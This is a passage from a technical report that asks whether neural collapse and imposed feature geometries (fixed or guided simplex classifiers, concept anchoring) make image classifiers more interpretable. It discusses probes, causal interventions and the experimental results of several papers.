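# Whether Imposing a Feature Geometry on a Neural Network Makes It More Interpretable

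## The question and the terms it needs

An image classifier is a neural network that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. It turns each picture into a long list of numbers, transforms that list through many layers, and uses the final list to pick a class in a simple last step. Suppose engineers train one on photographs of cats, dogs, trucks and ships. To understand it, an inspector plots the final list for each training photograph as a dot. The dots form four tight clusters, one for each class, equally far apart at the corners of a regular tetrahedron.

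The case is simplified but realistic. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, described this pattern in ordinary image classifiers that are trained long after they stop making mistakes on the training images. They named it neural collapse and counted better interpretability among its benefits. Researchers can also impose such a pattern by choosing each class's position before training.

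The inspector has learned that the network separates the four classes evenly, so that a cat is as far from a dog as from a truck. If the last step simply picks the nearest cluster, she can also predict the label of a new photograph from where its dot falls. But the plot would look the same if the network recognised ships by the water around them. It also does not show whether a given cat was black or indoors, or that cats resemble dogs more than they resemble trucks. The network may have discarded this information, or the information may remain in differences too small to see at the scale of the plot, in directions that the plot leaves out (four equally spaced points need only three dimensions, and the list may hold hundreds of numbers), or in some earlier layer.

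The question is whether a feature geometry makes a network easier to understand or only makes it look orderly, and in particular whether a designer gains anything by imposing one. Much of the disagreement comes from people using the same few terms to mean different things.

### Layers, representations and prototypes

A layer takes a vector, multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights, adds some constants, and usually passes the result through a non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The resulting numbers are called activations. A representation is the vector of activations at one layer for one input.

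The main reason to look at the whole vector rather than at single units is that networks tend to spread one piece of information over many units and to use one unit for several pieces. *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (Bau, 2024) gives another reason. In a feedforward network, where information flows in only one direction, the representation at one layer fully determines everything that comes after it.

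The network's last step is a linear classifier, which has one weight vector *w* and one constant *b* for each class. It computes the score *w* · *h* + *b* for the representation *h* and picks the class with the highest score. The class mean is the average representation of all training inputs with the same label. Papers on neural collapse usually subtract the average over all classes from it. A prototype is a reference vector that stands for a class or a concept. The network may learn the prototype, or the designer may fix it before training as a target for the representations, for instance by choosing the weight vectors *w* and never updating them.

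A toy version of the four-class network helps distinguish these. The cat prototype is at (1, 1, 1), the dog at (1, −1, −1), the truck at (−1, 1, −1) and the ship at (−1, −1, 1). Each has squared length 3 and any two have dot product −1, so every pair has cosine −1/3 and the four form the tetrahedron. If these four are also the weight vectors and the constants are zero, a photograph with representation (0.9, 1.1, 1.0) scores 3.0 for cat, −1.2 for dog, −0.8 for truck and −1.0 for ship.

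Suppose we add a fourth number to every representation, which is +0.01 if the photograph shows an outdoor scene and −0.01 if it does not. We give that number a weight of zero in the final linear classifier, so every label stays the same. The plot also looks the same.

### Two meanings of "feature"

In papers on neural collapse, a "feature" is the whole vector *h*, as in Papyan and colleagues' "last-layer features". Researchers who study what networks encode use the word for something smaller. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as a geometric structure in activation space, such as a direction, that corresponds to a concept and causally affects what the network does with that concept.

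"The features of a class collapse to a point" can mean that the vectors for inputs in that class converge, or that the network no longer encodes properties such as fur, wheels and water. Whether the network loses those properties is in dispute. From here on, "representation" means the vector, and "feature" means a property of the input that the network encodes, such as "is red" or "is outdoors". The one exception is the set phrase "feature geometry", which means the distances, angles and shapes formed by the representations of different inputs, classes or features. This definition of "feature" is looser than the survey's because it leaves open whether an encoded property has any effect, which has to be determined by experiment.

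### Probes, and three senses of "readable"

The standard tool for finding a feature is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from a network's representations while the network itself stays frozen. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives the example of a model that judges the sentiment of a text and a probe that predicts each word's part of speech from the model's representations. A linear probe compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold, which places a flat boundary in the space of activations. A non-linear probe has hidden layers of its own, so its boundary can bend. A probe with one modest hidden layer can easily separate cases that no flat boundary can, such as whether or not two activations have the same sign.

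Belinkov also complains that authors take a successful probe to show the "quality", "readability" or "usability" of information, often without defining these terms. Answering this report's question requires separating three senses.

A feature is decodable if a probe can recover it from the representation. In the toy network, a probe can decode "is outdoors" perfectly just by checking the sign of the fourth number.

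A feature is located if its position in the network is known before training. In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) trained a small autoencoder on colours. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input through a narrow middle layer and then reconstructs it. Before training, they reserved the direction (1, 0, 0, 0) in that layer for red, and an extra term in the training objective pulled a few labelled reds towards it.

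A network uses a feature if its output depends on that feature. To test this, a researcher has to change the feature inside the representation, run the remaining layers, and see whether the output changes. If ablating the red direction makes the autoencoder reconstruct red inputs badly but other colours well, the network was using that direction.

None of these properties implies the next. A decodable feature need not be located. A probe can find "is outdoors" in the toy network even though nobody knew beforehand where it was, because the probe learns that from labelled examples. If the designer had reserved the fourth number for "is outdoors" from the beginning, the feature would be located, but the network still would not use it. Changing the number from 0.01 to −0.01, or to 50, would leave every score the same, because the weight is zero. A network can also use a feature that has not been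 located, and ordinary networks depend on many features whose positions nobody has found.

### How much a probe can prove

The more a probe can learn on its own, the less its success reveals about what the network had already computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if a representation has lost nothing of its input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task on top of it. For example, a photograph's raw pixels contain everything visible in it, so a large enough probe on the pixels can tell cats from dogs, but the probe is then doing the image classification itself.

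Hewitt and Liang proposed comparing a probe's accuracy on a real task, such as tagging words with their part of speech, with its accuracy on a control task. The control task has the same set of possible answers, but each word gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it appears. The random tags correspond to nothing in the language, so a probe can succeed on them only by memorising. They define selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. High accuracy on both tasks is mainly evidence that the probe can memorise.

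Belinkov reports the opposing view of Pimentel and colleagues that the most complex probe is the right one, because it gives the best estimate of how much information the representation holds. This conflicts with the advice to use simple probes less than it seems to, since the two kinds of probe support different claims. A simple probe should be used to show that a feature is readily available for the next layer to use. Before claiming that a feature is gone, however, a researcher should have tried a powerful probe, because a linear probe may fail only because the feature is encoded nonlinearly.

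### Testing for use

Even a simple and selective probe does not show whether the network uses the information the probe found. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) gave a procedure for testing this by intervention, which is to find the information about a property, remove it from the representation, and measure how the model's behaviour changes. In the simplest case, the property lies along a single direction *v* of length one, and removing it changes the representation *h* to *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*. Researchers can also add a property instead of removing it, using activation patching. They take the part of the representation that carries the property in one input, insert it into the representation of an input that lacks the property, and see whether the output shifts accordingly.

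Both tests can mislead. Removing a property may also damage other information that shares its direction, and the output may worsen because of that damage instead. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) uses two controls to check for this. Removing random directions should do less harm than removing the property, and explicitly giving the property back to the model should restore its performance. An unchanged output is also hard to interpret. Barez and colleagues warn that a network may hold the same information in several places, so removing one copy may change little even if the network uses that information.

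Researchers often try to show that a network carries out a particular algorithm by looking for a map between its representations and the algorithm's variables. Changing a variable through the map should change the network's output as the algorithm predicts. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly weak assumptions a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm. A successful intervention is therefore evidence that the network carries out the algorithm only if the researcher has limited the map beforehand, for example to linear maps. This is the same problem that expressive probes have, but it applies to causal tests.

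### Erased and concealed

Suppose "is outdoors" does not show up in the plot of four clusters. It is either erased, meaning the representation no longer contains it, or concealed, meaning it is still there but the usual inspection misses it.

Some pairs of cat photographs differ only in that one was taken outdoors. If a layer computes identical vectors for both members of every such pair, it has erased the difference, and by Bau's observation no later layer can restore it. An earlier layer may still have it, so a claim of erasure needs to specify the layer. In the toy network, setting the fourth number to zero for every photograph erases the feature from within each class, while leaving that number at ±0.01 conceals the feature. These cases look the same in the plot, and they have the same class means because averaging removes whatever varies inside a class.

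If most of the cats in the data are indoors and most of the ships are not, a probe can predict "outdoors" fairly well from the class alone. Above-chance accuracy over the whole dataset therefore doesn't show whether information about the setting survives inside a cluster. To show that, the test has to compare photographs of the same class.

### The two positions

If nobody fixes a feature's location in advance, researchers have to find it afterwards. A probe needs labelled examples of each property, so it can find only what someone thought to label. The main tool for searching without labels is the sparse autoencoder, a second model trained to reconstruct each representation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a direction and try to name it. The survey by Barez and colleagues lists several failure modes of sparse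 autoencoders, including directions that never activate, duplicate directions, and collections that differ between training runs. Goodfire, an interpretability company, objects that the method breaks a representation into many separate directions and so doesn't capture the shape they form together.

Fraser and Wielopolski want to set a concept's location during training instead of searching for it afterwards. If red has a known direction, for example, an engineer can suppress or delete it directly. They argue that training is the right time to do this because networks become hard to reshape after an early period. They also expect little disruption, because the concepts that matter for safety are probably a tiny part of what a large model encodes, so a designer could fix a handful and let the others arrange themselves. The result of Sutter and colleagues suggests another advantage. A location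 chosen before training has not been fitted to the outcome of an intervention, so a successful intervention there is harder to dismiss as a product of fitting.

A sceptic can accept that a feature's location is known but doubt that knowing it is very useful. The designer chose the labels, and training pushed the labelled inputs to the chosen place, so finding them there confirms that the training worked but reveals little about the computation in the earlier layers. For example, a network that recognises ships by the water will still put them at the ship corner. The network may also keep a second copy of the feature elsewhere and compute its output from that copy. Finally, the method covers only concepts that somebody listed, but a good reason to inspect a network is to find concepts nobody thought of. Barez and colleagues note that some of these may have no natural human description.

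Both sides can accept that a feature is easier to find when its location is fixed. They disagree about how often the network actually uses a feature found this way, and about what happens to everything the designer did not assign a location.

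## Neural collapse in ordinary training

To see what an imposed geometry changes, it helps to know what geometry networks develop in ordinary training. When an image classifier stops making mistakes on its training images, its loss, the number that training reduces, is still above zero because it also penalises correct answers that score only slightly above the alternatives. Papyan and colleagues call the rest of the run the terminal phase of training. They used four properties, NC1 to NC4, to describe how the last layer's representations collapse during this phase.

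### NC1: each class shrinks to its mean

Under NC1, the representations of all training images in a class converge on the class mean. The usual measure compares two covariance matrices, which record how much a set of vectors varies in each direction. Write *h* for a representation, μ_k for the mean of class *k*, and μ_G for the overall mean. The within-class covariance Σ_W is the average of (*h* − μ_k)(*h* − μ_k)ᵀ over all training images. The between-class covariance Σ_B is the average of (μ_k − μ_G)(μ_k − μ_G)ᵀ over the *K* classes. Then

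NC1 = (1/*K*) tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and † denotes the pseudo-inverse, which inverts a matrix in the directions where it is non-zero and is zero in the others. The result is roughly the ratio of the scatter within classes to the spread between them.

Suppose the class means in the toy network of the previous section are its four prototypes. Then Σ_B is the identity matrix. If each of the three numbers varies within a class with a standard deviation of 0.1, then NC1 = (3 × 0.01)/4 = 0.0075.

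Adding back the fourth number, the ±0.01 that marks whether a photograph is outdoors, doesn't change NC1 if half the photographs in each class are outdoor ones. Every class mean then has a zero in the fourth place, so Σ_B and its pseudo-inverse are zero there too. NC1 would be the same even if the fourth number were ±50. Papyan and colleagues' formal definition counts this variation because it requires Σ_W itself to go to zero, but the measure they plotted doesn't. *K* class means vary in at most *K* − 1 directions, and the measure leaves out variation in all the others. For a network with 512 numbers in its last layer and ten classes, that is at least 503 directions.

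### NC2: the means form a simplex

NC2 is about the class means after subtracting μ_G from each. They become equally long, with the same angle between every pair, and that angle is as wide as it can be. This arrangement is the simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex ETF. In its standard position it consists of the columns of

*M* = √(*K*/(*K* − 1)) (*I* − (1/*K*) **1** **1**ᵀ)

where *I* is the identity matrix and **1** is a column of *K* ones. Any rotated or rescaled copy counts as well.

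For *K* = 4, the first column is √(4/3) times (3/4, −1/4, −1/4, −1/4), and each of the other columns has its 3/4 in a different place. Every column has length one. The dot product of two columns is (4/3)(−3/16 − 3/16 + 1/16 + 1/16) = −1/3, which gives an angle of about 109.5 degrees, as in the tetrahedron. For *K* = 1000, the cosine is −1/999, so columns that are as far apart as possible are only about 90.06 degrees apart.

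The angle can't be wider because a squared length cannot be negative. If *K* vectors of length one have the same cosine *c* between every pair, the squared length of their sum is *K* + *K*(*K* − 1)*c*, so *c* is at least −1/(*K* − 1). The simplex reaches this limit, so its vectors add up to zero. No other linear relation holds among them, so they span exactly *K* − 1 dimensions. Three vectors span a plane, four span ordinary space, and a thousand span 999 dimensions.

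### NC3 and NC4: the last step becomes a nearest-mean rule

The other two properties concern the network's final linear classifier. Under NC3, its weight vectors become proportional to the centred class means. Under NC4, choosing the class with the highest score gives the same result as choosing the class with the nearest mean. NC4 is measured as the share of images on which the two rules disagree.

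NC4 follows from the others by a short calculation. The squared distance from *h* to a mean μ is ‖*h*‖² − 2*h* · μ + ‖μ‖². The first term is the same for every class, and the last is too if the means are equally long, so the nearest mean is the one with the largest dot product. For the photograph at (0.9, 1.1, 1.0), the toy network's scores ranked the classes cat, truck, ship, dog. The squared distances to their means give the same order, at 0.02, 7.62, 8.02 and 8.42. Papyan and colleagues proved more generally that NC3 and NC4 follow from NC1 and NC2 once the last layer is the best linear classifier for the collapsed representations, so most of the empirical content is in NC1 and NC2.

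### The 2020 experiments

Papyan and colleagues trained three families of image networks (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven datasets, ranging from MNIST (handwritten digits) to ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). They used the same number of training images for every class and minimised the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Training lasted 300 epochs (passes through the data) on ImageNet and 350 on the other datasets. They defined the terminal phase as starting when training accuracy reached 99.9%, or 99.6% on ImageNet. They set these thresholds below 100% because some of the labels are wrong and a network may never fit them. They trained 480 networks, trying 10 or 25 learning rates for each of the 21 combinations of network family and dataset and keeping the rate that gave the lowest final test error.

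The distances from collapse shrank during training and kept shrinking long after training error reached zero. The group measured NC4 on test images, so the nearest-mean rule also describes how these networks classify images outside the training set.

The paper's abstract lists "better generalization performance, better robustness, and better interpretability" as benefits of the geometry. The paper reports measurements of the first two but none of interpretability. Test accuracy rose during the terminal phase by a median of 0.35 percentage points, although it fell in three of the 21 combinations, including DenseNet on ImageNet, where it dropped from 65.0% to 62.4%. It also took larger changes to an image to change the networks' answer.

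What the group meant by "interpretability" has to be inferred from their argument. They attribute "clear interpretability" to the "highly symmetric and rigid mathematical structure", and they say that the symmetries make trained classifiers much simpler to analyse. It is thus the last step that becomes interpretable, because an analyst has *K* points and a rule to choose the nearest instead of a large table of learned weights.

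That is a real but narrow simplification. The class is decodable from the representation, and the last step uses it. But the class is not located in the sense of the previous section. The definition allows any rotation, so before training the analyst knows the angle between cat and dog but not the direction of either. The four properties also do not cover features such as "is outdoors".

The group's explanation of why a simplex is a good arrangement makes this limit clearer. They treat the class means as codewords, with a cap on their length, sent over a channel with a small amount of random noise. As the noise goes to zero, the simplex gives the lowest rate of decoding errors. In this model, any differences between one cat and another are noise.

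### Why the optimum is collapse

Most of the theory starts from the unconstrained features model, a simplification that Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020) introduced in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*. Because large networks can map their training images to almost any representations, the model drops the network and treats each image's representation as a free vector. Training then chooses these vectors together with the classifier's weights *W* and constants *b*. In the version from *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2021), training minimises the cross-entropy loss plus penalties on the squared sizes of the representations, *W* and *b*. The penalties stand in for weight decay, the usual practice of discouraging large weights.

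This problem has a collapsed solution because averaging representations within a class improves the objective. If two cats have different representations, replacing both with their average doesn't raise the average loss on the two cats, since the loss is convex in the representations, and it strictly lowers the penalty on squared lengths. An optimal solution therefore has no scatter inside a class, which is NC1.

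Cross-entropy depends only on the gaps between the correct class's score and the other scores. A component shared by all the class weight vectors adds the same amount to every score, so it increases the weight penalty without changing the gaps. The best solution therefore has no shared component, and the weight vectors sum to zero. Starting from equal gaps, narrowing one raises the loss more than widening another by the same amount lowers it, which favours keeping the gaps equal. Vectors that sum to zero and have equal lengths and equal angles between them form a simplex.

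This is only a sketch, but Zhu and colleagues fully proved that, with classes of equal size and at least *K* dimensions (one more than the geometry needs), the simplex ETFs are the only global minima. With more than *K* dimensions, every other point where the slope is zero is a saddle, with a direction that leads downhill, so gradient descent is very unlikely to get stuck there.

The model leaves out the input. *Neural Collapse*, a review by Kothapalli (2022), describes the free vectors as disconnected from all the earlier layers and from the images. Mixon and colleagues note that their model is defined only on the training points and cannot generalise to others. Nothing in it makes similar photographs have similar representations. If two almost identical pictures have different labels, the model places them at different corners, and their similarity adds nothing to the loss.

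Zhu and colleagues tested whether real networks collapse even when the labels are meaningless. They trained simple four-layer networks and ResNet18s of various widths on CIFAR10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, after replacing every label with a random one. The networks that were wide enough memorised the random labels, and their representations also collapsed. A plot of the last layer of such a network would show tight, evenly spaced clusters, each an arbitrary collection of pictures. A clean simplex is therefore no evidence that the network has learned anything the members of a class have in common.

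The same paper reports a less extreme case with correct labels. Networks trained with three different optimisation methods all collapsed on the training data, but their test accuracy differed noticeably. The geometry of the training features therefore does not determine how the earlier layers process a new image.

Some later theory includes the network in the analysis. *Beyond Unconstrained Features* (2024) covers shallow networks and general data, and *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) extends the optimality claim to deep architectures in current use.

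### What centring does to a claim of a simplex

NC2 concerns class means from which the overall mean has already gone, and this matters more than it may seem to. Take any *K* orthogonal vectors v₁, …, v_K, each of length *a*. Let *m* be their mean. Each v_i has dot product *a*² with itself and zero with the rest, so v_i · *m* = *a*²/*K*, and *m* · *m* = *a*²/*K* too. For two different vectors,

(v_i − *m*) · (v_j − *m*) = 0 − *a*²/*K* − *a*²/*K* + *a*²/*K* = −*a*²/*K*

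and for a vector with itself,

(v_i − *m*) · (v_i − *m*) = *a*² − *a*²/*K* = *a*²(*K* − 1)/*K*

Dividing the first by the second gives a cosine of −1/(*K* − 1) for every pair. The centred vectors are a simplex ETF. For example, centring (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) gives three vectors in a plane at 120 degrees to one another.

The same cancellation works for any *K* distinct vectors with equal lengths and equal pairwise angles. So when researchers centre the class means and report a simplex, they have found that the classes are equally far apart, but not where they lie relative to the origin. Before centring, the means could have formed a simplex or an orthogonal frame, a set of equally long vectors at right angles.

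*Empirical Study of Observable Sets in Multiclass Quantum Classification* (2026) goes further and treats the two kinds of collapse as equivalent, because subtracting the mean turns an orthogonal frame into a simplex. They are equivalent in the distances between classes, but they give different readings when an inspector projects an uncentred representation onto a class's direction. A cat's projection onto the dog direction is zero in an orthogonal frame and negative in a simplex.

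The distinction matters in practice because many networks apply a ReLU at the end of the last hidden layer, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Two vectors without negative entries can't have a negative dot product, so the uncentred class means in these networks can be at most orthogonal and never form a simplex.

In *Topological Neural Collapse*, Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026) report a result that would fit with this. They trained networks with six hidden layers of 4,096 ReLU units, using a squared-error loss. By the end of training, between 24% and 56% of the last layer's units, depending on the dataset, were never active for a given class, and most of these were active for some other class. They suggest one possible explanation is that the class means overlap very little, which would put the means close to an orthogonal frame. They note that their evidence is only correlational.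 If they are right, inspecting single units could reveal something about the classes that the centred measure leaves out.

Their figures also show how far the class means can be from an exact simplex. The NC2 column below gives the distance, after scaling, between the matrix of dot products of the centred class means and that of an exact simplex, so zero is a perfect match. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing, and CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 classes.

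| Dataset | NC1 before → after training | NC2 before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.25 → 0.004 | 0.70 → 0.27 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.85 → 0.002 | 0.84 → 0.19 |
| CIFAR-10 | 21.3 → 0.034 | 1.01 → 0.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | 48.1 → 0.0013 | 1.27 → 0.19 |

NC1 falls at least three-hundredfold on every dataset, but NC2 ends well above zero. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost orthogonal, so after centring they almost form a simplex. For *K* random directions in *d* dimensions, NC2 is about √(*K*/*d*), which is 0.05 for ten classes and 4,096 dimensions. That is closer to a simplex than any of the trained networks in the table. Training did produce the even spacing in these networks, since they started far from it. But even spacing alone is easy to get in a wide layer, so a reported simplex means little without the NC1 figure and a random baseline.

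### Labels and bias can decide the shape

Centring hides the difference between a simplex and an orthogonal frame. *The role of class encoding in neural collapse* (Massion, Makhlouf and Massart, 2026) determines which of the two training produces in the unconstrained features model with squared-error loss. In this setting, the scores must match a target vector for each class. The targets are usually one-hot, such as (1, 0, 0, 0) for cat and (0, 1, 0, 0) for dog when there are four classes. These targets form an orthogonal frame, and their average is (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4).

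The classifier's constants *b*, known as its bias, can produce the average of the targets directly. If the bias is not penalised, the weights and representations only have to produce the centred targets, which form a simplex. If a penalty limits the size of the bias, the weights and representations also have to produce part of the average, and the class means shift towards an orthogonal frame.

The transition has an exact form. Let λ_W, λ_H and λ_b be the strengths of the penalties on weights, representations and bias, let *n* be the number of images per class, and let *c* = *K*√(*n*λ_Wλ_H), which the theorem requires to be below 1. If λ_b is at most *c*/(1 − *c*), the uncentred class means form an exact simplex. Above that threshold, their dot products are proportional to the entries of

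*I* − (*s*/*K*) **1** **1**ᵀ, with *s* = *c*/(λ_b(1 − *c*))

and *s* falls from 1 towards 0 as the penalty grows. For four classes and *c* = 0.1, the threshold is about 0.11. Doubling the penalty to 0.22 gives *s* = 1/2, a cosine of −1/7 and an angle of about 98 degrees. With no bias at all, the angle is 90.

The targets matter as much as the penalty. If an engineer writes the label for cat as (3/4, −1/4, −1/4, −1/4), which is already centred, Massion and colleagues' results imply that the best bias is zero at any penalty and that the class means always form a simplex. In this model, which of the two shapes appears depends on how someone wrote the labels and penalised the bias, not on what the images show.

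Changing the labels affects the other properties differently. When classes are equal in size, NC1 holds for any choice of targets, by the averaging argument above. NC3 can fail, because rotating all the target vectors rotates the classifier's weights but not the class means. The two then no longer line up, although a single rotation would realign them. It is still an open question which targets lead to NC2 in general.

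The paper trains no networks, so it is still unknown how closely real ones follow the formula. The result also should not be applied to cross-entropy loss, which stays the same when a constant is added to every score. In Zhu and colleagues' cross-entropy version of the model, the optimum is a simplex however strong the bias penalty is.

### How far back the collapse reaches

Papyan and colleagues looked only at the last layer. How far back collapse extends matters because researchers can still look for features that the last layer has lost in any earlier layers that have not collapsed.

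*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) includes a small experiment on this, using a network with three hidden layers and 1,000 MNIST digits. The last hidden layer collapsed first, and the layer before it collapsed later and less completely. In deeper networks, the effect can extend to much earlier layers. *On the Implicit Bias Towards Minimal Depth of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) found that once a network has more than a certain number of layers, the nearest-mean rule separates the classes almost perfectly in all of its top layers.

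Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, measured neural collapse in every layer of a six-layer fully connected network, and in the convolutional layers of a VGG11 and a ResNet18, on five datasets. Within-class scatter fell mostly in the earlier layers and then levelled off, while the class means kept moving apart through the whole depth of the network. On easy datasets such as MNIST, picking the nearest class mean in a fairly early layer gave the same answers as the full network, but on CIFAR-100 this was true only of the final layers.

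Going back a layer or two may therefore not recover lost features. Later layers cannot restore what an early layer erases, and on an easy task much of the shrinkage in within-class scatter happens early. How early may depend on the details of training. Parker and colleagues saw no clear drop in scatter on CIFAR-100, though they described those measurements as noisy. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto, who based their networks on the same fully connected design, found that scatter fell at every layer on all four of their datasets, including CIFAR-100.

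## Methods for prescribing a geometry

Ordinary training on balanced classes tends towards a simplex whose orientation nobody can predict. To know the orientation in advance, a designer can choose an arrangement and train the network to fit it. The methods below differ in what the designer fixes: the weights of the final classifier, only the shape those weights form, the positions of the class means, the lengths of the vectors, or the weights of earlier layers. All of them arrange whole classes, whereas Fraser and Wielopolski's method reserves a direction for a single concept, red.

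These methods were mostly designed to improve accuracy on unbalanced data, speed up training or make networks smaller. Their evaluations measured those outcomes, and often closeness to neural collapse, but none tested whether the network became easier to interpret.

### What a fixed direction leaves open

Suppose a designer fixes the toy network's four weight vectors at the corners of a tetrahedron, gives each of them length one, and sets the constants to zero. A cat photograph has a representation of length *s* that points exactly at the cat corner. Its score is *s* for cat and −*s*/3 for each of the other classes. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the total, so the probability of cat is

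*p* = e^*s* / (e^*s* + 3e^(−*s*/3)) = 1 / (1 + 3e^(−4*s*/3))

At *s* = 1 this is about 0.56, and at *s* = 10 it is above 0.9999. The network's confidence differs greatly even though the representation points in the ideal direction both times.

The designer has therefore fixed the directions of the vectors but not their lengths, and each method has to handle the free lengths somehow. During training, the network can reduce the cross-entropy loss just by making its vectors longer, without improving their arrangement. The chosen label doesn't depend on *s*, so the length could encode something else, such as whether the cat is outdoors, and someone inspecting a plot of directions would not see it.

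### Fixing the classifier's weights

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Neural Collapse in Imbalanced Learning*, set the classifier's weights to the vectors of a randomly rotated simplex ETF before training and kept them fixed, so only the earlier layers learned. Zhu and colleagues had already tried a fixed simplex, which saved computation but brought no other benefit. Yang and colleagues fixed the classifier because a learned one can go wrong when some classes are much smaller than others.

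Keeping a classifier's weight vectors fixed during training prevents minority collapse, in which the vectors for rare classes drift together and may merge. Suppose the training set contains photographs of 5,000 cats, 5,000 dogs, 50 trucks and 50 ships. In ordinary training, each truck photograph pulls the truck vector towards its own representation, while every other photograph pushes it away in proportion to the probability the network wrongly gives to "truck". The push from 10,050 photographs outweighs the pull from 50. The cats and dogs push the ship vector in nearly the same direction, so the truck and ship vectors move closer together.

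Yang and colleagues proved that fixing the weights restores the simplex in a version of the unconstrained features model that caps the length of each representation. The best solution puts every representation in the direction of its class's weight vector, at the greatest length the cap allows, however unequal the classes are. As in the other theory of this kind, the representations are free vectors, so a real network may be unable to reach that solution. For example, a network whose last hidden layer ends in a ReLU can't reach it. The dog corner of the toy network is at (1, −1, −1), and the closest direction that a ReLU allows is (1, 0, 0), whose cosine with the corner is only 0.58.

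They also replaced the cross-entropy loss. If *w* is the weight vector of the correct class, *h* the representation, and *r* the product of their permitted lengths, the dot-regression loss is

*L* = (*w* · *h* − *r*)² / (2*r*)

The dot-regression loss doesn't include the other classes. Suppose a cat's representation lies exactly at the dog corner and all lengths are one. A small step down the cross-entropy loss moves it along *w*(cat) − 0.41*w*(dog), towards the cat corner and away from the dog corner. The dot-regression loss moves it along (4/3)*w*(cat), in the direction of its target vector. A learned classifier needs the push away from other classes to keep them apart, but here the designer has already separated them.

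The cap on length is essential because, without it, any representation with the right projection onto *w* would have zero loss, whatever its other components were.

In the experiments, the group set the length of each weight vector according to the number of images in its class, so the unbalanced runs had the angles of a simplex but not its equal lengths. On a version of CIFAR-10 whose smallest class had 0.5% as many images as its largest, the method raised a ResNet's accuracy from 67.3% to 71.9%. On balanced CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy from 93.6% to 92.0%. Both comparisons used Mixup, which blends pairs of training images. On an unbalanced version of ImageNet, the gain was 7.2 percentage points after 90 epochs but only 0.4 after 180, so most of it came from faster training. The new loss was needed at the most extreme imbalance, where, without Mixup, a fixed simplex trained with cross-entropy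 reached 60.4% and a learned classifier reached 66.1%.

The group also found that the cosines between class means varied much less from pair to pair than in ordinary networks. The method gives each class a location in the sense of the first section, so an inspector can write down the direction assigned to "cat" before the network has seen an image. That direction is random, however, and a later section discusses the drawbacks.

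### Fixing the shape but letting it turn

A simplex is equally good in any orientation, so a network trained towards a randomly chosen orientation has to learn to align its features with it unnecessarily. In *Guiding Neural Collapse*, Markou, Ajanthan and Gould (2024) avoided this by computing the simplex nearest to the current class means at every training step and using it as the classifier's weights.

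Let *H* be the matrix of centred class means, scaled to a total size of one, and let *M* be a standard simplex of the same size. The method searches for the matrix *U* that minimises

‖*H* − *UM*‖² + (δ/2) ‖*U* − *U*_prev‖²

where *U* may rotate the simplex but not change its shape, and *U*_prev is the solution from the previous step. The second term is there because a simplex of *K* vectors has only *K* − 1 dimensions, which leaves part of *U* without any effect on the fit. Without that term, the classifier could jump between equally good solutions. With a very large δ the simplex would stay where it was, which is the fixed classifier again; the experiments used 0.001.

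At each step, the network processes a batch of images, and the method updates a running average of the class means. It then solves for *U*, sets the weights, computes the cross-entropy loss, and adjusts the earlier layers. The full version also accounts for how changing the representations would change *U*. This raises memory use from 2.7 to 18.9 gigabytes for a ResNet50 on CIFAR-100, so the group left it out on ImageNet. Including it made little difference to performance on small datasets.

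One method scales every representation to length one and multiplies the scores by 5. With ten classes, a representation exactly at the corner assigned to its class then gets a probability of about 0.97. With 1,000 classes, it gets only about 0.13, because the 999 wrong classes each take a small share. This low probability would not mean that the network is unsure, so judging the network's confidence requires knowing both the scale and the number of classes.

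The table gives median test accuracy over five runs, in per cent, after 200 epochs.

| Dataset and network | Learned classifier | Fixed simplex | Nearest simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG13 | 90.3 | 72.5 | 91.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet50 | 51.3 | 48.0 | 50.5 |
| STL10, ResNet50 | 63.6 | 64.3 | 62.8 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 60.0 | 61.5 | 65.4 |

The fixed simplex was unreliable on CIFAR-10 with VGG13, where accuracy ranged from 56.9% to 90.5% across five runs. The nearest-simplex method stayed between 90.6% and 91.5%. The large gain on ImageNet again comes mostly from faster training, since Markou and colleagues note that the ordinary method, with the same optimiser, reportedly reaches 65.5% at epoch 350.

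The fixed simplex in this comparison was oriented so that every activation after the first *K*, where *K* is the number of classes, has a weight of zero. With ten classes and 512 activations, the last 502 affect the scores only through their combined size, because the representation is scaled to length one and large values there shrink the first ten. Two cat images could therefore have quite different values in those 502 activations and still get the same scores.

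Letting the simplex rotate during training removes part of the appeal of a fixed geometry. The designer still knows the angle between "cat" and "dog" in advance, but she must read the trained weights to find the direction of "cat", as with an ordinary classifier.

### Fixing the class means and the form of the clusters

The methods described so far fix weights and rely on training to align the representations with them. In *Simplex Deep Linear Discriminant Analysis*, Bolatov, Tezekbayev and Assylbekov (2026) instead fixed where the representations should lie and what shape each cluster should have.

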